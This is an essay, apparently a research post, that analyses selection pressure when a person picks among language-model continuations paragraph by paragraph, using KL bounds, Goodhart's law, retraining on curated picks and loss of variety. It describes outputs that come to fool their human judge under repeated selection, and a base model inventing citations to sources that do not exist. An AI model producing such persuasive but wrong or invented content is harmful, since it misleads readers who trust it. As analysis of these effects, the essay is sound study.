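A model writes a text with a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its paragraphs, each given the ones before. The same holds for someone who chooses each paragraph in turn. The logarithm of q(y)/p(y) is therefore a sum with one term per paragraph, and the KL divergence for the whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each step. If she takes the best of k samples at each of m steps, no step can add more than a single pick would, so

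KL ≤ m · [ln k − (k − 1)/k]

Beirami and colleagues prove this for blockwise best-of-n, in which a program samples several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats this from there until the text ends. When the text's length varies, m is the expected number of blocks. janus describes nearly the same routine for Loom, except that a person scores the continuations and decides each time how many to read.

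With four samples at each of fifty steps, the limit is 31.8 nats. A single pick would need about 180 trillion samples to match it. With sixteen steps, a person can reach 10 nats by reading only 64 paragraphs, while a single pick would take 60,000 samples.

The saving in reading is largest for long texts. Suppose a text has fifty paragraphs whose qualities are independent, the text's quality is their average, and the reader makes no errors. The last column of the table is in standard deviations of a single paragraph's quality.

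| Method | Paragraphs read | Maximum pressure in nats | Gain in average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of 4 complete texts | 200 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Pick one of 200 complete texts | 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.39 |
| Pick one of 4 paragraphs, 50 times | 200 | 31.8 | 1.03 |

Each paragraph in the last row is only the best of four, so none is extreme, but the complete text is very unusual. Averages vary little between complete texts, so a gain of 1.03 puts this text more than seven standard deviations above an ordinary one. If the reader chooses for a confident tone, she gets fifty slightly overconfident paragraphs, which together make a text more confident than any she would ever see by sampling complete texts. Extremal Goodhart can therefore occur even if she never reads more than four options at a time.

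### How one choice carries over to the next paragraph

A model continues in the manner of what it has already written, so real paragraphs aren't independent. Suppose half of all paragraphs are confident and half hesitant, and each has a 90% chance of matching the one before. If the researcher with the catalyst picks a confident opening and then accepts every paragraph the model offers, the sixth paragraph is still confident 66% of the time.

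If she instead keeps choosing among four, and takes a confident paragraph whenever there is one, about 93% of her texts are confident throughout, compared with 0.3% of unsteered ones. This takes less than 6 nats of pressure, because after a confident paragraph most of the samples are confident anyway, so her choice makes little difference. A text can therefore become completely one-sided with much less pressure than the limit of 31.8 nats, which applies when she has fine-grained preferences among all the paragraphs at every step.

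The formula also assumes that she never returns to an earlier fork. In Loom she can do so after reading how a branch develops, so she selects among whole branches as well as among paragraphs. The total selection pressure can then exceed the formula's limit for the path she ends up with.

### Choosing before the text is finished

Blockwise best-of-n needs a score for an unfinished text. Beirami and colleagues cite an argument that this score should be a value function, which is the score the finished text is expected to get if the model continues from that point. For the researcher, the best opening paragraph is the one most likely to lead to a correct explanation, which may not be the one that reads best.

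For example, one opening might list three measurements that any explanation has to account for, and another might propose a single mechanism. Suppose the first leads to a correct explanation 30% of the time and the second 15%. The second is probably more exciting to read. If the person choosing picks it, the remaining paragraphs will be built on its mechanism, and she can then only choose between better and worse arguments for it.

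She could estimate each opening's value by sampling a few complete continuations and seeing how they end. This takes more reading, and her judgement of the endings is still a proxy, but she would at least be judging complete explanations. She could also begin with several openings that propose different mechanisms and continue each for a while before dropping any.

Choosing step by step works extremely well for defects that are visible within a paragraph. Suppose one paragraph in ten contains a serious error, independently of the others. Then only 0.5% of unsteered fifty-paragraph texts are free of these errors. If the researcher can recognize every such error, choosing among four paragraphs at each step raises that share to 99.5%, because all four rarely contain one. If she can't recognize the errors, and they don't affect how a paragraph reads, the share stays at 0.5% however carefully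 she chooses, though her choices would still make the text much more fluent.

Contradictions between distant paragraphs, and gaps in an argument whose steps each seem reasonable, are harder to catch than an error within one paragraph. Beirami and colleagues report that blockwise selection generally achieves a similar balance of reward and KL divergence to selection among complete texts, with a tenth as many samples per choice. However, their method uses a program that can score partial texts, and a person may judge unfinished explanations less well than finished ones.

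### What the curator adds

In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern argues that repeated selection adds value because it puts information into a work that the model alone would not have supplied. He calls generated media "slop" when the audience would lose nothing by reading the prompt instead. He estimates that the typical blog illustration, the first sample from a prompt of one to three words, contains less than 10 bits from its maker, while his own picture of an eye in a jar contains up to 65. Five to ten rounds of choosing among four images supply at most 20 of those bits, and the text prompt supplies another 20. The rest come from a style reference, small edits and his past ratings.

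The distribution of images shifts by less than Gwern's count of choices. At 0.64 nats per round, five to ten rounds shift it by at most 3.2 to 6.4 nats, or 4.6 to 9.2 bits. Janus's habits allow a similar estimate for text. Someone who accepts one completion in five at every paragraph applies 1.6 nats of selection each time, or 80 nats (116 bits) over fifty paragraphs. Some of this selection only keeps a base model's text coherent. Gwern likewise estimates that he wasted about 25 of his bits, largely on rejecting or repairing images with faults, such as mangled hands, that a better model wouldn't have produced.

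A large number of bits shows only that the maker chose a lot, so Gwern's case for value depends on what he was choosing for. In a second example, he wanted to illustrate his theory that a short story by Gene Wolfe is secretly about vampires. He describes rejecting many unsuitable samples and making variations of the reasonable ones until a picture expressed the theory. He admits that the final picture doesn't make it clear that the children are skating.

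He also proposes a test in which people would rate images from different stages of this process, each shown with the article it illustrates. He predicts that the later stages would satisfy them much more. An illustration works if viewers find it rewarding, so their impressions are close to the goal, as they are for a story. Viewers' satisfaction would be much weaker evidence about whether fifty rounds of choosing improve an explanation of a catalyst.

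### Selecting a feature and asking for it

After a few sessions, the researcher will notice what her favorite texts have in common, and she may start asking the model for it. Unlike selecting for a feature, asking for it exposes her to causal Goodhart, in which she gets the feature without the quality that accompanied it in her favorites.

Suppose, for example, that 20% of the sampled explanations cite a relevant paper. Of these, 40% are right, compared with 15% of the others, so 20% of all explanations are right. The difference could arise because explanations that give the right mechanism tend to cite the paper that describes it.

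If the researcher samples ten explanations and picks one with a citation, or any one if none has a citation, her pick is right 37% of the time. If she then adds "cite the relevant literature" to her prompt, the model might attach citations to the same explanations it would have written anyway. Every explanation would then have a citation, like her earlier winners, but only 20% would be right, and a citation would no longer help her tell the better explanations from the worse.

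A model can write citations to sources that don't exist. *language ex machina* is an essay by code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, which a person curated on Loom with occasional small edits. The curator warns that most of its links don't lead to existing addresses. Such links do little harm in an experimental essay, but they would mislead a chemist who took them as a sign of careful work.

Manheim and Garrabrant identify three points where an intervention can break the link between goal and proxy, and each has a counterpart in prompting and editing.

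In ordinary samples, a correct mechanism leads to a citation, and the citation improves the reader's impression. Asking for citations intervenes on the middle step, so the text includes a citation whether or not the mechanism is correct.

The researcher can also manipulate the metric directly, for instance by polishing the prose of an explanation until it convinces her, without changing the chemistry. This is easy to do by accident in Loom, where she can fix a clumsy sentence in a moment and then compare the edited sample with unedited ones.

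Intervening on a shared cause is less harmful. Suppose correctness and style both depend on how expert the imitated author is, and she writes a prompt that makes every sample sound like the work of a specialist in surface chemistry. The explanations may well become more correct, but she will gain less by choosing among them, because her impression was informative only when the samples differed in expertise. In the extreme case, where expertise was the only link between style and correctness, the best of forty is no more likely to be right than the first. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which makes scores on two tests less closely correlated.

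As with citations, picking longer samples can help, but if she asks for 800 words, a model with only 300 words' worth of ideas may repeat itself to fill the space.

### When typing a feature in does no harm

The position of the feature matters for a model that writes from left to right. Its only input is the text so far, which doesn't record which words came from a person. If the researcher types an opening sentence that cites a paper, the model continues as it would if it had written the sentence itself. So if samples that open with this citation are usually right, explanations that follow her typed sentence will be right equally often. A citation she adds at the end can't affect the explanation above it.

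An instruction such as "cite the relevant literature" differs from a typed citation because it has the model continue a text that contains a request, and there is no reason to expect the 40% to carry over. For the same reason, choosing an opening in Loom doesn't break the relationship between openings and what follows, even though it changes every later sample.

Typing can also add a lot of pressure. Inserting a fixed phrase adds pressure equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would have written it there. Gwern assumes at most half a bit per character for image prompts. At that rate, a forty-character phrase adds 20 bits, as much as picking the best of four options about 22 times.

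Theorists disagree about whether causal Goodhart requires a mistake. Mateusz holds that all Goodhart problems stem from misunderstanding how the intervention, the target and the measurement are causally related. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that causal Goodhart can happen without any misunderstanding, and give the example of someone who builds so many windmills that the wind changes. Both views fit part of the researcher's case. Once she requests citations, they stop being evidence of correctness, even if she understands why. But this will lead her to pick a worse text only if she keeps treating them as evidence.

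### Training a model on the picks

A developer can train a model to imitate the chosen texts, which makes the influence of past choices permanent. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-n outputs this way to train Llama 2. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of selection pressure to evolution, where the options in each generation come from those selected in the last.

If each of four texts is already the best of four, the best of them is the best of sixteen. So if the model imitates the chosen texts perfectly, then after t rounds of picking the best of k and retraining, a single sample is equivalent to the best of kᵗ samples from the original model. The table shows this for k = 4. Its last column uses the earlier example, in which one text in a thousand fools the reader completely and beats every honest text.

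| Rounds of training | Equivalent single pick | Pressure in nats | Samples that fool the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 64% |

After five rounds, most samples are of a kind she would rarely have seen before, even though she never chose among more than four at a time. Real training is less exact. If she makes only a hundred picks in the first round, there is a two-thirds chance that none of them is a text that fools her, and the model may then never learn to write one.

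Retraining also removes the protection that inconsistent choosers have. With large batches, someone who chooses by the softmax rule multiplies a text's probability by a factor proportional to e^(β·a), where a is the text's appeal. If a model learns the resulting distribution and writes the next round's texts, she applies the same factor again, so after t rounds the total factor is proportional to e^(t·β·a). The earlier chooser, whose pressure could never exceed 4 nats in a single round, can exert up to 40 nats over ten. Her momentary errors cancel out over many picks, but her stable preferences, including her biases, accumulate.

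*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) proves that if people choose according to a fixed reward, repeated retraining on their choices drives the average reward to its maximum, even though the retraining uses neither the reward nor the rejected samples. In the paper's experiments on small images and artificial data, the procedure amplified biases in the reward. The theorem is a warning for a biased chooser, because the retraining maximizes how much the texts appeal to her.

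They also analyzed the effect of including some real data in each round, which can stabilize the process. In the table's example, choosing among four makes a rare text that always wins about four times as common. If picks make up a share c of the training texts and samples from the original model make up the rest, such texts keep multiplying only when 4c is greater than 1. The share of texts that fool the reader settles at about 0.4% with 20% picks, but rises to about 46% with 50% picks.

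### Loss of variety

Each round of training also narrows what the model writes. After five rounds of best-of-four, 64% of samples are texts that the chooser would have ranked in the top thousandth of the original model's output. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on Gwern's website, describes a severe loss of diversity in models tuned on human preferences, with some refusing to write poetry that doesn't rhyme.

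A narrower model gives the next person less variety to choose from. Suppose the correct explanation of the catalyst involves two interacting mechanisms, but only 5% of the samples give such an explanation, and the researcher likes those least. In an ordinary session she passes them over, but they can still appear the next time she samples. If a model is trained on her picks from sets of four, their share falls to about six in a million after one round, and she can't easily bring them back even if her taste changes. She can avoid this by keeping the original model and returning to it from time to time.

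### Judging the finished text afresh

The person who steered a text is a poor judge of how well it turned out. Suppose the reader's bias and noise each have half the variance of the paragraphs' true quality, and she picks the best of four paragraphs fifty times. As she chooses, her picks seem 1.46 standard deviations better than average. When she rereads them a month later, the noise is new, so the average falls to 1.09. Their true quality averages 0.73. Rereading can't remove the remaining 0.36, because she judges the paragraphs by the same taste she used to choose them.

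A colleague who doesn't share that taste would rate the text at about 0.73 on average. He should read the whole text without seeing the rejected branches, since she may have filled gaps in the argument from passages she read and discarded. Comparing it with unsteered base-model texts of the same length would be too easy a test, because most of those become incoherent. A text that someone else steered, or a tuned model's answer to the same question, is a better comparison.

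He also needs to know which features she asked for or typed in, so he doesn't count them as signs of quality. For the explanation with citations, he could first judge the argument without them, then look up each paper and check whether it supports the claim.
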